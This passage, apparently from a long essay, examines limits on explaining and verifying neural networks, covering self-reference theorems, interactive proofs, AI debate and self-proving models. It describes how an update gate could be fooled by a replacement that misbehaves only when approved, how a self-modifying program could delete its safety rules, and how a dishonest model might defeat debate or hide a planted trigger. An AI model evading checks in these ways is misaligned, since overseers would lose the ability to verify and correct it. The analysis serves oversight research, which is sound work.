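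Very small irregularities can cause this. The function 2x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never differs from the line 2x by more than 0.001, but its slope is 12 at x = 0 and −8 at about x = 0.0003. Either slope alone would give a badly wrong estimate of the overall trend.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for four widely used kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | What the person receives | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
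|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How steeply the output changes with each feature | any differentiable function | a function with limited slopes that change slowly |
| SHAP | Each feature's share of the credit for the output | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor | A rule, and the percentage (below 100%) of matching inputs that get the same decision | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
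| Counterfactual | Some input that gets a different decision | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |

Stronger versions of anchors and counterfactuals remain informative even for complex models, because each establishes the output across a whole region of inputs. An anchor does this when its rule holds for every matching input. A counterfactual does it when it is guaranteed to be the nearest input with a different decision, since every closer input must then get the same decision as the original. In practice, programs search for counterfactuals using shortcuts that can't guarantee the nearest one.

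Guarantees like these also make explanations harder to compute. Explanations that guarantee something about a complex model's outputs on other inputs, such as sufficient reasons, can be intractable to find or even to check. The explanations in the table that are easy to compute give no such guarantee.

Günther and colleagues also prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, provided that the rules don't overlap). A sufficiently complex function can satisfy each explanation in a tiny region and still do anything at the other sampled points. This is another form of Arvan's problem of too little evidence. The standard is strict because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. Someone with good reason to think that sudden jumps are rare could still learn something from a gradient. Günther and colleagues leave such probable conclusions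 to future work.

The framework suits a rejected applicant better than an interpretability researcher, because it measures how much an explanation reveals about a network's outputs. A researcher who has the weights has already narrowed the possible functions down to one, so by this definition no explanation could tell them anything new, even though they may still need one to understand how the network works.

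The proposed remedy is to give people facts about the model along with the explanation. For example, a bank might report that the slope stays nearly the same for any income within £5,000 of the applicant's. In the abstract of an invited talk for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026), Ulrike von Luxburg, who co-wrote the study, describes this as adding "concrete, valid interpretations". She questions whether explanations without them can meet the requirements of the European AI Act.

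Someone has to verify the added facts, which may itself be a hard problem for a large network. An explanation that passes the test may also be of little use. The proof that SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth relies on samples large enough to cover all the tree's endpoints. For a tree 30 questions deep, that is about a billion inputs. So far the results cover only data in tables, such as loan applications, and Günther and colleagues leave language models for later.

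### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Yampolskiy also argues that people may be unable to follow an accurate explanation even if they have time to read it. Human short-term memory holds about seven items, and some concepts may require more intelligence than anyone has. He compares this to explaining quantum physics to a small child.

Chess offers a partial test, because the best programs are far stronger than the best human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts correspond to patterns in the program's activations. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a later effort to find concepts that human players don't already have.

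The researchers compared the sequences of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered. They used AlphaZero's activations to compute a direction, a weighted combination of neurons, that was more strongly present along the preferred sequence. They kept a direction only if it seemed to reflect AlphaZero's games better than it reflected human games, and if examples of it helped another AI system choose better moves. They then produced a set of chess puzzles from each remaining direction.

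Four grandmasters each solved puzzles on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

One concept involved using a bishop threat to provoke one of Black's pawns to advance before putting the bishop on its natural square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept found AlphaZero's plan in none of the first four puzzles and in two of the last four.

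Each grandmaster attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so the fourth grandmaster's improvement was from six correct answers to seven. All four studied AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no comparison group that only practised, and the new puzzles may have been easier. But Schut and colleagues noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the last round and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

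A more important limitation is that the researchers chose the concepts because they were teachable. The study therefore suggests that people can learn some things from AlphaZero that they don't already know, but it can't show how much of what AlphaZero has learned is both new to people and teachable.

The grandmasters' progress also shows that the length of an explanation depends on who receives it. The published version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), notes that the concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying them. A few examples were enough for experts but would mean little to a beginner. Conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one object when given another as input, captures part of this. Someone who already has the right concepts needs fewer bits, and learning a new concept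 can shorten every later explanation that uses it. The limit on human understanding is therefore not a fixed number of bits.

Chess may be an unusually favourable case. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, it is hard to tell how fully the grandmasters understood the concepts, and science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Scientists also have to explain their methods to one another, so being able to pick the right answer wouldn't be enough for them. According to the summary, the physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce physics solutions that physicists can't understand, and he hopes that tools, perhaps also based on AI, will break these into manageable pieces.

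## Self-reference: whether a system can hold a full account of itself

An explanation too long for any person to read could still fit on a computer, so a network might be able to use an account of itself that no human could follow. Some writers think this is impossible because a system that studies itself meets a limit it would not meet if it studied something else. That limit would support the no-help premise for a reason unrelated to running time or length.

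### A program that defies its predictor

Suppose someone had written PREDICT, a program that takes the code of any program that outputs 0 or 1, always finishes, and correctly reports which it will be. They could then write a program called OPPOSITE that does the following:

1. Obtain OPPOSITE's own code.
2. Run PREDICT on that code and call the result p.
3. Output 1 − p.

OPPOSITE outputs 0 if PREDICT gives 1, and 1 if PREDICT gives 0. PREDICT is wrong either way, so no such predictor can exist. This is a diagonal argument, like the proof that the halting problem is undecidable.

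A time limit makes it possible to predict any program's answer, but not always quickly. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) treats a program that hasn't answered within T steps as having answered 0, so anyone can find its answer by running it for T steps. But if a predictor always needed clearly fewer than T steps, the program OPPOSITE would have time to run it and reverse the result. A predictor that works for every program must therefore sometimes take longer than the program it predicts. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* similarly shows that every universal predictor is too slow to make some predictions about its own actions.

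Lloyd concludes that predicting a decision takes at least as much effort as making it. His proof shows this only for some decisions, and only for prediction methods that must work for every decider. For example, a program that counts to a billion and then outputs 0 is easy to predict without doing the counting. Similarly, Lloyd recounts that for years he studied the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant at length and then ordered the same dish, as his wife always knew he would.

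*Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) argues that an agent also can't work out, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead its own predictions will stay accurate. It gives only a proof sketch, and its claim concerns guarantees that hold from every starting point. Weather forecasters have no such guarantee, but they know from experience that their forecasts for tomorrow are better than those for next week.

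### Predictions that the system never sees

OPPOSITE can defy PREDICT only because it gets the prediction while it is still running. Aaronson (2013) points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that one agent, Alice, can still predict another, Bob, if she has slightly more computing power than he does. Apart from constant factors, one program can simulate any computation of n² steps in n^2.0001 steps, which is about 0.1% more when n is a million. Alice must not tell Bob her prediction beforehand, but she can seal it in an envelope for him to open afterwards.

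A neural network is easier to predict than a person because its weights are files that can be copied. A researcher, who could even be another instance of the same network, can run a copy on the same input with the same random choices and get the same output, apart from rounding differences between machines. This creates no contradiction as long as the original doesn't receive the result before it answers. Past runs don't raise the problem, because their outputs can no longer change. Most interpretability research avoids it too, because it studies frozen weights and recorded activations.

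A model sometimes reads predictions about itself, for example in a prompt, but a researcher can still describe how it responds to them. "It outputs the opposite of what the predictor gives" is a complete and correct explanation of OPPOSITE for any real predictor that always answers, and OPPOSITE has room to store that sentence. So a program can be easy to understand even if every attempt to predict it from inside its own run fails.

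A prediction can stay correct even after the system has seen it, if the prediction is a probability. In an example from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a machine queries an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines, about whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half. The machine outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". A definite "yes" would therefore make the probability 0 and a definite "no" would make it 1, so both answers would be wrong. The only consistent solution is a probability of one half, with the oracle answering "yes" or "no" with equal probability.

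Similarly, many networks can receive a prediction of their own output that remains correct after they receive it. Suppose a network receives the predicted probability p that it will output 1 as a number, and its actual probability of outputting 1 changes continuously with p. Then at least one value of p is correct, because a continuous curve that stays between 0 and 1 must meet the line where the actual probability equals p.

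### The claim of a blind spot in every self-model

In *Representational Incompleteness*, Spivack, a technology entrepreneur, presents a theorem that the proof assistant Lean has checked. Spivack takes it to mean that every self-model has a permanent blind spot and that interpretability has a structural ceiling.

The theorem treats a self-model as a table. In this example, each row lists what one program outputs when it receives the code of each of three programs.

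| | Given A's code | Given B's code | Given C's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Program B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right reads 0, 1, 0. Reversing each entry gives 1, 0, 1, which isn't in the table because it differs from A's row in the first column, B's in the second and C's in the third. Adding it as a fourth row also requires a fourth column, and reversing the longer diagonal gives another missing row. The theorem holds for any table and any rule that changes every possible value.

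The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the table omits anything about the programs it covers. The table above gives every output of A, B and C on these inputs, and the missing row describes none of them. A self-model would have a blind spot only if the system itself behaved like the missing row, by looking up its own entry in the model and then doing something else. OPPOSITE does this because its author designed it to, but a trained network need not.

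In *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, Spivack argues that no sufficiently expressive system can have an internal procedure that always answers and correctly certifies a non-trivial behavioural property. Spivack concludes that asking a model to explain itself can't be a complete method, and that outside evaluators are necessary.

The proof resembles that of Rice's theorem, which applies equally to outside procedures, so it gives no reason to prefer them. It also requires a system that can run any program, and a network with a fixed context window can't. Spivack further proves that evaluators who all catch the same problems certify no more together than one does alone, while evaluators who catch different problems can certify more. This is sensible advice, but a single model could follow it by running several different tests.

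### Whether there is room for a copy

Another argument is that a computer can't always record its exact state in only part of its memory. A computer with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states. If it sets aside k bits to record its own state, and k is less than M, there are only 2ᵏ possible records, so some different states must share one. A record that could distinguish every possible state would take up all M bits and leave no room for a program to use it.

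A running copy also leads to a regress. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) considers a computer that simulates the universe it belongs to. The simulated universe has to contain the computer, which has to run its own simulation, and so on until a level runs out of resources.

Both arguments hold only for a system that keeps an exact, up-to-date copy of its whole state inside its own memory. Studying a trained network doesn't require such a copy. The weights don't change while the network runs, so a copy on another disk stays accurate. A researcher needs only the weights and the text to reconstruct the activations from a past conversation. A text of 1,000 tokens takes up about two kilobytes if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens.

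*Undecidability everywhere?* distinguishes between a self-description that a system receives from outside and one that it builds by examining itself. It describes the second as generally impossible, partly because the examination interferes with the system. A model that receives its weights as a file is in the first, easier position, and reading the file doesn't disturb the weights in use. But the file is too big to read at once. Even at one token per weight, seven billion weights would fill a million-token context window 7,000 times. The model would have to write programs to analyse the file, as human researchers do.

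### A program that contains its own code

The regress might seem to rule out even a program that contains its own code, since the copy would have to contain another copy. Programmers avoid this by using one piece of text twice. An instruction in English can do the same:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

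Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction. Here is a version in the programming language Python:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The first half stores a template under the name c. The second half prints the template after replacing %r with the template itself, in quotation marks, and %% with a single %. The output is the complete line of code. Programmers call a program that prints its own code a quine.

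A program can also do something with its own code other than print it. This one prints 51, the number of characters in the line:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(len(c %% c))'; print(len(c % c))
```

Stephen Kleene proved the general result, his recursion theorem, in 1938. For any computable task that takes a program's code as input, there is a program that performs the task on its own code. The first step of OPPOSITE is therefore always possible. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compares quines to John von Neumann's design for a machine that reproduces itself. One part of the machine builds whatever a blueprint describes, and another copies the blueprint without interpreting it. This avoids a regress because the blueprint doesn't have to describe itself.

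Kleene's theorem shows that a system can contain a complete description of itself, but it also helps people construct programs like OPPOSITE. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses the theorem to prove a limit on the automatic approval of updates. The paper assumes a gate that takes the code of an agent and of its proposed replacement, and always returns a decision. An argument of this kind can use a replacement that obtains its own code, runs the gate on it, and then misbehaves if approved and behaves well if rejected, so the gate's decision is wrong either way.

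Rejecting a good replacement is a much less serious mistake than accepting a bad one, because it only means missing an improvement. A cautious gate could therefore still be safe. The trick also fails if the replacement cannot access the gate or has too little time to run it.

A network with a fixed context window isn't a full programming language, so Kleene's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. It does apply to the code that an agent writes and runs, given enough memory.

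### Having the code, running it and understanding it

A program can print its own code even if that output is no use to people or to the program. Likewise, a model can have access to a file of its weights and still be unable to answer most questions about them.

By Kleene's theorem, there is also a program that simulates the first T steps of its own run. The limit matters because each simulated copy is itself running a simulation. Suppose simulating one step takes ten steps. After a million steps, the program has reproduced the first 100,000 steps of its run. In those steps, the simulated copy has reproduced 10,000 steps of the copy inside it, and the sixth copy has taken one step. The program can reproduce earlier parts of its run this way, but the simulation always lags behind the run itself.

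The time a language model needs to simulate itself depends on how it does the simulation. A model with seven billion weights performs about 14 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. If it had access to its weights and did this arithmetic in its chain of thought, it would need more than four years to predict one token of its own output, even at one operation per token and 100 tokens per second. If it could instead run a copy of itself on a computer, the prediction would take a fraction of a second.

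Understanding a network means having a description that answers many questions without a separate run for each. Understanding a network can be much harder than simulating it, or easier, as with OPPOSITE, whose three steps take a minute to read. The network that encodes a logical formula runs quickly on any one input, but determining whether it ever outputs 1 is NP-complete. This is just as hard for an outside investigator, so the difficulty doesn't come from self-reference.

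### What Gödel's and Löb's theorems require

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems are about formal theories, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel used a trick much like the one in a quine to construct a sentence G that amounts to "this theory does not prove G". If the theory proved G, that proof could be checked within the theory, so the theory would also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. So a consistent theory doesn't prove G, and G is therefore true. Gödel also showed that such a theory can't prove its own consistency.

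Martin Löb extended this result in 1955. He showed that a theory can prove "if S is provable in this theory, then S is true" only if it can also prove S. Gödel's result is the case where S is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, proving "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1 is true" amounts to proving that the theory is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved this would also prove 0 = 1, and so be inconsistent.

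A hypothetical agent that acts only on proofs and wants to build a successor would like to prove that any action its successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same theory, Löb's theorem blocks that proof. The blog post *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, by iohanngrig, describes attempts to avoid this problem by assigning probabilities to statements instead of requiring proofs. One of them, logical induction, avoids the most severe form of the problem but is too slow to use at scale.

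As iohanngrig also points out, a language model isn't a formal theory, and it is unclear what it would mean for one to be consistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, but a model that contradicts itself from one conversation to the next won't necessarily assert everything. If a model uses a proof assistant, Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply to the assistant's theory, and they restrict human mathematicians who rely on that theory as much as they restrict the model.

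There is a more direct reason why Gödel's theorems don't limit explanations of finite networks. If a network outputs 1 on some input, the record of the computation proves it. If it outputs 0 on all 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs, the 2³⁰⁰ records together prove that, though nobody could write the proof down. True statements without a proof, such as G, always concern infinitely many cases.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) cites Gödel's theorem as a reason why language models can't explain themselves, taking it to show that a sufficiently complex formal system can't fully describe itself from within. But Gödel could construct his unprovable sentence only because arithmetic can describe a theory's rules of proof exactly. Alfred Tarski's theorem that such a theory can't define which of its own sentences are true is closer to Cheng's claim, but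 it is also about formal theories, not language models.

Cheng also rejects using a larger model to explain a smaller one, because the larger model would then need an explanation too. But a doctor can explain a patient's illness even if nobody can explain the doctor's brain. Cheng objects to collaboration between people and models because neither can fully explain itself, but even if that is true, each might be able to explain the other.

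Cheng's main argument, which doesn't depend on Gödel, starts from the premise that a full explanation would be a set of readable rules. Cheng equates this with an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built from rules supplied by human experts. Since expert systems are less capable than language models, Cheng concludes that no such explanation can exist. The rules people managed to write down weren't good enough, but that doesn't show that no set of rules could be, particularly if researchers derived them from a trained network.

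*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026) claims that a finite system can't come up with the theorem that states its own limits, although it can understand the theorem if someone else supplies it. Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers, comes very close to doing what Buono rules out. It proves that if it is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then it can't prove its own consistency. It needs the "if" because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, so proving that there is anything it can't prove would amount to proving its own consistency. Buono also applies the result to neural networks and language models, but the theorem covers only consistent systems that contain enough arithmetic to encode statements about themselves. A language model may well contradict itself, so it isn't clear that the theorem applies to one.

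### Checking one's own rules

Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, argues that self-knowledge is intractable, a weaker claim than that it is impossible. Young considers a statement with several ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and a list of constraints on how the meanings can combine. The statement is true exactly when some choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints. Deciding whether it is true is NP-complete, because the terms can act as the variables of a logical formula and the constraints as its clauses.

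In Young's example, a model has to be helpful, be honest and protect privacy.

| Term | One meaning | The other meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | provide what users request | serve users' best interests |
| Honest | don't state falsehoods | actively correct misconceptions |
| Privacy | don't share data externally | don't record conversations |

A model that provides whatever users request needs a record of the conversation, so it can't follow the stricter meaning of privacy. A model that actively corrects misconceptions has to serve users' best interests, because a correction may go against their request. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints.

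The theorem does not depend on self-reference, because an outsider with the same terms and constraints must solve exactly the same problem. A model that finds a consistent interpretation can output it as a certificate for anyone to check. The theorem also concerns a model's written rules, not its weights.

Young suggests that if a system quickly answers questions involving complicated rules, it can't have completely verified its interpretation of them. This may be true in the worst case, but twenty ambiguous terms with two possible meanings each have about a million combinations, which a computer can check in moments. Young replies that attackers look for the worst cases. This reply is convincing if users can introduce new terms and constraints through their prompts, but less so for a fixed set of rules, which the developer can check once in advance.

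An interpretation can also be consistent without being the intended one. In the example, the five consistent interpretations include both meanings of every term. Young therefore proposes asking whether all consistent interpretations agree on the terms that matter for safety, and conjectures that this is harder still. If they disagree, the system should stop or ask a person. Young also advises developers to write principles that overlap as little as possible, so that the meaning of one rarely depends on the meaning of another.

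### The proposed introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to build a program that simulates its own code for T steps, evaluates the record of the simulation, and outputs a modified version of the code, which can then do the same. They prove that a series of these modifications can turn the program into any other program, and can also change how it modifies itself. They conjecture that an AI system can keep modifying itself without outside help only if it starts with this kind of architecture, and they call this requirement the introspection threshold.

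Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee progress. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no procedure can decide, for every modification, whether it is an improvement. And since the program can rewrite any of its code, it may remove or alter a safety rule written there. They conclude that something outside the program, which the program can't change, has to enforce such rules.

Some researchers judge current language models by whether they can model themselves, simulate themselves, detect their own errors and use the results to improve. These researchers find only partial and unreliable versions of these abilities, which they call quasi-introspection. They suggest several reasons: a model can't read its own weights as it runs, a single pass through the network allows only limited computation, and a model's statements about itself may just repeat patterns from its training text.

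This is a reasonable verdict on a chatbot without tools, but parts of the argument are weak. Zhang and colleagues think that a network can only describe its weights approximately, because weights are numbers, not symbols. But a computer stores every weight as a fixed string of bits, which is easy to copy exactly. They also write that true introspection requires simulations nested to any depth, although their own program stops after T steps.

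An agent that has its weights as a file, and a computer to run them on, can already get past both of these obstacles, because it can hold an exact description of its network and run a copy for as many steps as the computer allows. To find out how the network works, it would still need the same experiments and analysis as anyone else with the file.

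## Finding an explanation and checking one: what an untrusted model can add

A model that studies its own weights has to do the same work as any other investigator, but it could do that work for people and give them the results. According to the no-help premise, this wouldn't lift the limit. The model may be mistaken or dishonest, so people would need to check its results, and whether the premise is right depends on how much easier it is to check a result than to find it.

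The premise holds for undecidable questions, since the model is itself an algorithm. But a model can settle individual cases by supplying certificates. If a program halts, the number of steps it takes is a certificate, because anyone can run the program for that long and see it stop. If it runs forever, the certificate can be a mathematical proof, as Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem is for a program that searches for counterexamples to the theorem. Some programs that run forever must lack such a proof, though. If they all had one, anyone could decide whether a program halts by running it while searching through all possible proofs, since one of the two would eventually give the answer.

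### Three claims about a network

Suppose again that a secret combination of 300 on-off inputs makes a network do something dangerous. If a model finds the combination, anyone can confirm it by running the network once, without trusting the model. That run doesn't rule out other combinations that also work. If the model reports that it found nothing, there is no combination to test.

A small circuit for one input is similarly hard to find but takes only one run to check. For the network that encodes a list of acquaintances, a model could name 50 people who all know each other, and a checker would need to look up only 1,225 pairs. The claim that no smaller circuit exists is harder to check, because it covers every smaller circuit.

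Claims about all inputs have the same difficulty. If every true claim of the form "this network outputs 0 on every input" had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP. But many individual claims do have one. For example, "no number greater than 6 divides both 84 and 30" covers infinitely many numbers, but the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6 proves it. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side, so it divides 6 and cannot be greater than 6.

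Software can have such certificates too. In a talk, De Moura (2026), the chief architect of the Lean proof assistant, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote a widely used compression library in Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. But programmers designed that library to do a job they could define. A trained network may lack the regularities that make a short proof possible, and the no-coincidence conjecture concerns a version of that question.

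### Questioning a prover

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares checking a certificate to reading a proof in a book, because the reader can't ask the author questions. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover who has unlimited power and may lie. An interactive proof must be complete, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and sound, meaning no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim except with a small probability.

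Suppose two lists record who knows whom among 50 people, with numbers instead of names. If both describe the same group, numbered differently, the renumbering that turns one into the other is a certificate. If they don't, none of the roughly 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible renumberings works, and there is no obvious short proof of that. But the verifier can secretly pick one of the lists, renumber it at random, and ask the prover which list it came from. If the lists differ in more than their numbering, a powerful prover can always tell. Otherwise the prover can only guess, because the renumbered list is equally likely to have come from either. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

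*iSMC* (2026) presents a program that checks system designs and certifies its results by interactive proof. The paper notes that the verifier's random choices are essential. If a prover could predict every question, it could write down all the answers beforehand, and that record would be an ordinary certificate.

In 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published a method that lets a prover convince a verifier of a total over all inputs. The earlier network A − B outputs 1 when at least one of its two inputs is on, so its outputs for the four input combinations add up to 3. The formula x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ gives the same outputs, and it can also be evaluated at numbers other than 0 and 1. The prover can use this formula to convince the verifier that the total is 3.

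1. The prover adds up the formula for x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, leaving x₁ open, and sends the result, 1 + x₁. The verifier tries x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x₁, say 5. The prover's expression gives 6, so the prover now has to show that the total for x₁ = 5 is 6.
3. The prover sends the formula with x₁ = 5, which is 5 − 4x₂. The verifier tries x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1 and gets 5 + 1 = 6.
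4. The verifier picks a random value for x₂, say 7. The prover's expression gives −23. The original formula gives 5 + 7 − 35, which is also −23, so the verifier accepts.

A prover who claims that the total is 4 can't send 1 + x₁, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, and has to send a different straight line. Two different lines cross at most once, so unless the verifier picks the crossing point, the prover has to defend another false claim. This repeats until the claim is about a single value that the verifier can compute.

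With 300 inputs, this takes 300 rounds instead of 2³⁰⁰ runs. For a complicated formula, the lines become curves, which can cross more often, but the verifier can keep the risk negligible by choosing from a large enough range of numbers. A prover can therefore convince a weak verifier that no assignment satisfies a formula, even if that claim has no short certificate.

*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, explains that Adi Shamir extended the result in 1992 to every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ, and an algorithm with that much memory can also do the counting in #P. A verifier could therefore confirm answers about sufficient reasons, the smallest circuit that works on all inputs, and even whether a computer with a fixed memory will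 ever stop.

The no-help premise is therefore false in theory for intractable questions, but in practice the theorem removes only the verifier's difficulty. For a network with 300 inputs, the obvious way to produce the prover's first message is to add up the outputs for all 2³⁰⁰ input combinations, which neither a real model nor a person can do.

### Debate between two models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that a second model should do the questioning. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, one more than the true number. Bob asks how many are in each half of the range. If her two figures add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half and gives two new counts, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which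 a judge can check. The judge needs no secret random choices, because Bob picks the questions.

They proved that debates of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge can solve every problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. They call this only an analogy because they don't expect trainable models to play that well. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, instead of only the part in dispute.

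Bob can lose a debate even when he knows that Alice is wrong. Suppose she claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. To point to the false claim, Bob has to know roughly where a factor is, and no known method finds factors of such numbers in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. Alice doesn't know where her argument fails either. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that it had arisen spontaneously in experiments.

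It would also affect debates about networks. If Alice claims that a network has no secret trigger, she can divide the inputs into those with x₁ on and those with x₁ off. Bob may have good evidence that someone planted a trigger but not know which half it is in.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from that subclaim until it reaches one that a person can judge directly. Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob's estimate is, but only if she gets the direction right. She also gets a reward at the start if Bob's estimate for the whole claim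 agrees with her answer.

With the disputed prime, Bob can give each of ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the smaller factor. Alice doesn't know which range it is in, so she will probably pick one without it. Bob is then off by only 10 percentage points, and by about one point if she does the same again. She gains little from the later rounds and nearly nothing at the start, because Bob's test has already shown him that the number isn't prime.

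Now suppose Alice is honest and Bob lies. His estimates must eventually contradict each other or the human judgement, and since later rounds carry larger rewards, Alice then recovers more than she has lost. This assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in Bob's estimates can't add up to a large error about the main claim. The paper measures stability by a number ρ (rho). If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the main claim has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong.

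For example, suppose that 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Errors in 50 of those 200, or a quarter of them, would overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps fails if any one step is wrong, so its ρ is 100.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a stable argument earns a guaranteed minimum, whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, some Bob can keep her average earnings low using only moderately more computation than she does, even if her argument is unstable. A model trained as Alice therefore does best by answering nearly all questions correctly. This result holds on average and doesn't guarantee the right verdict in any particular debate. The proof also constructs Bob using a procedure that requires knowing the right answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training would find him. A July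 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which is a problem for claims about all inputs. The claim "this network never outputs 1" holds only if both halves of the inputs are free of triggers, as are both halves of each half, and so on. With ρ equal to 2 in each of 300 rounds, Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/2³⁰¹ of the maximum, which is far too small to train on. The protocol is better suited to claims supported by many pieces of partial evidence, such as "this neuron mostly responds to curves". Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate only the rest.

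### Models that prove their answers

A test score of 90% doesn't show whether a model's answer to a particular question is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to give an answer and then prove it to a verifier, an ordinary program that people have written and analysed. The verifier rejects wrong answers with high probability on every input, whatever the model does. The model's own guarantee is only an average, so a model that is 90% self-proving gives an answer and convinces the verifier on 90% of typical inputs.

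The model can be trained in two ways. In transcript learning, it imitates conversations in which the verifier accepted the proof. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it produces its own conversations and learns from those the verifier accepts. The second method needs no example conversations, but the model must already succeed occasionally. Amit and colleagues regard the now common practice of training language models with automatically checked rewards as a version of the second method.

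*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* tested the approach on the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, a model would answer 6 and could prove it with −1 and 3, since −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. A verifier must also check that 6 divides both numbers. After training on transcripts that included intermediate steps, the model proved its answer in 96% of cases. In the other 4%, the user at least knows not to rely on the answer.

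The experiment is small, but the theory covers any problem with an interactive proof, and so all of PSPACE. The model proves that its answer is right, but a proof that 6 is the greatest common divisor doesn't show which neurons found it. To use the method for self-interpretation, people would have to write verifiers for claims about the network itself. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), by Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day, uses trained verifiers that see only a model's answers. It notes that methods which look inside the model give stronger guarantees but don't yet work at the same scale, and proposes combining the two approaches.

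### Who checks the checker

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly. But people get tired and make mistakes. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model verifying near the limit of its ability may also reject a sound argument or miss a flaw, so the formal guarantees no longer hold.

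Yampolskiy's *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) warns that each verifier may need another to check it, and that a verifier that checks itself could wrongly report that it is correct. Lean limits this problem by keeping the trusted part small. That part, a program called the kernel, checks every proof, so nobody has to trust whatever produced the proof (Subramanian, *Lean*, MIT lecture notes, 2026). People can also export a proof and check it with a different program. The kernel's developers fixed a bug in 2026 that affected its soundness, but the kernel is still much easier to examine than a language model.

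### What a valid proof can leave out

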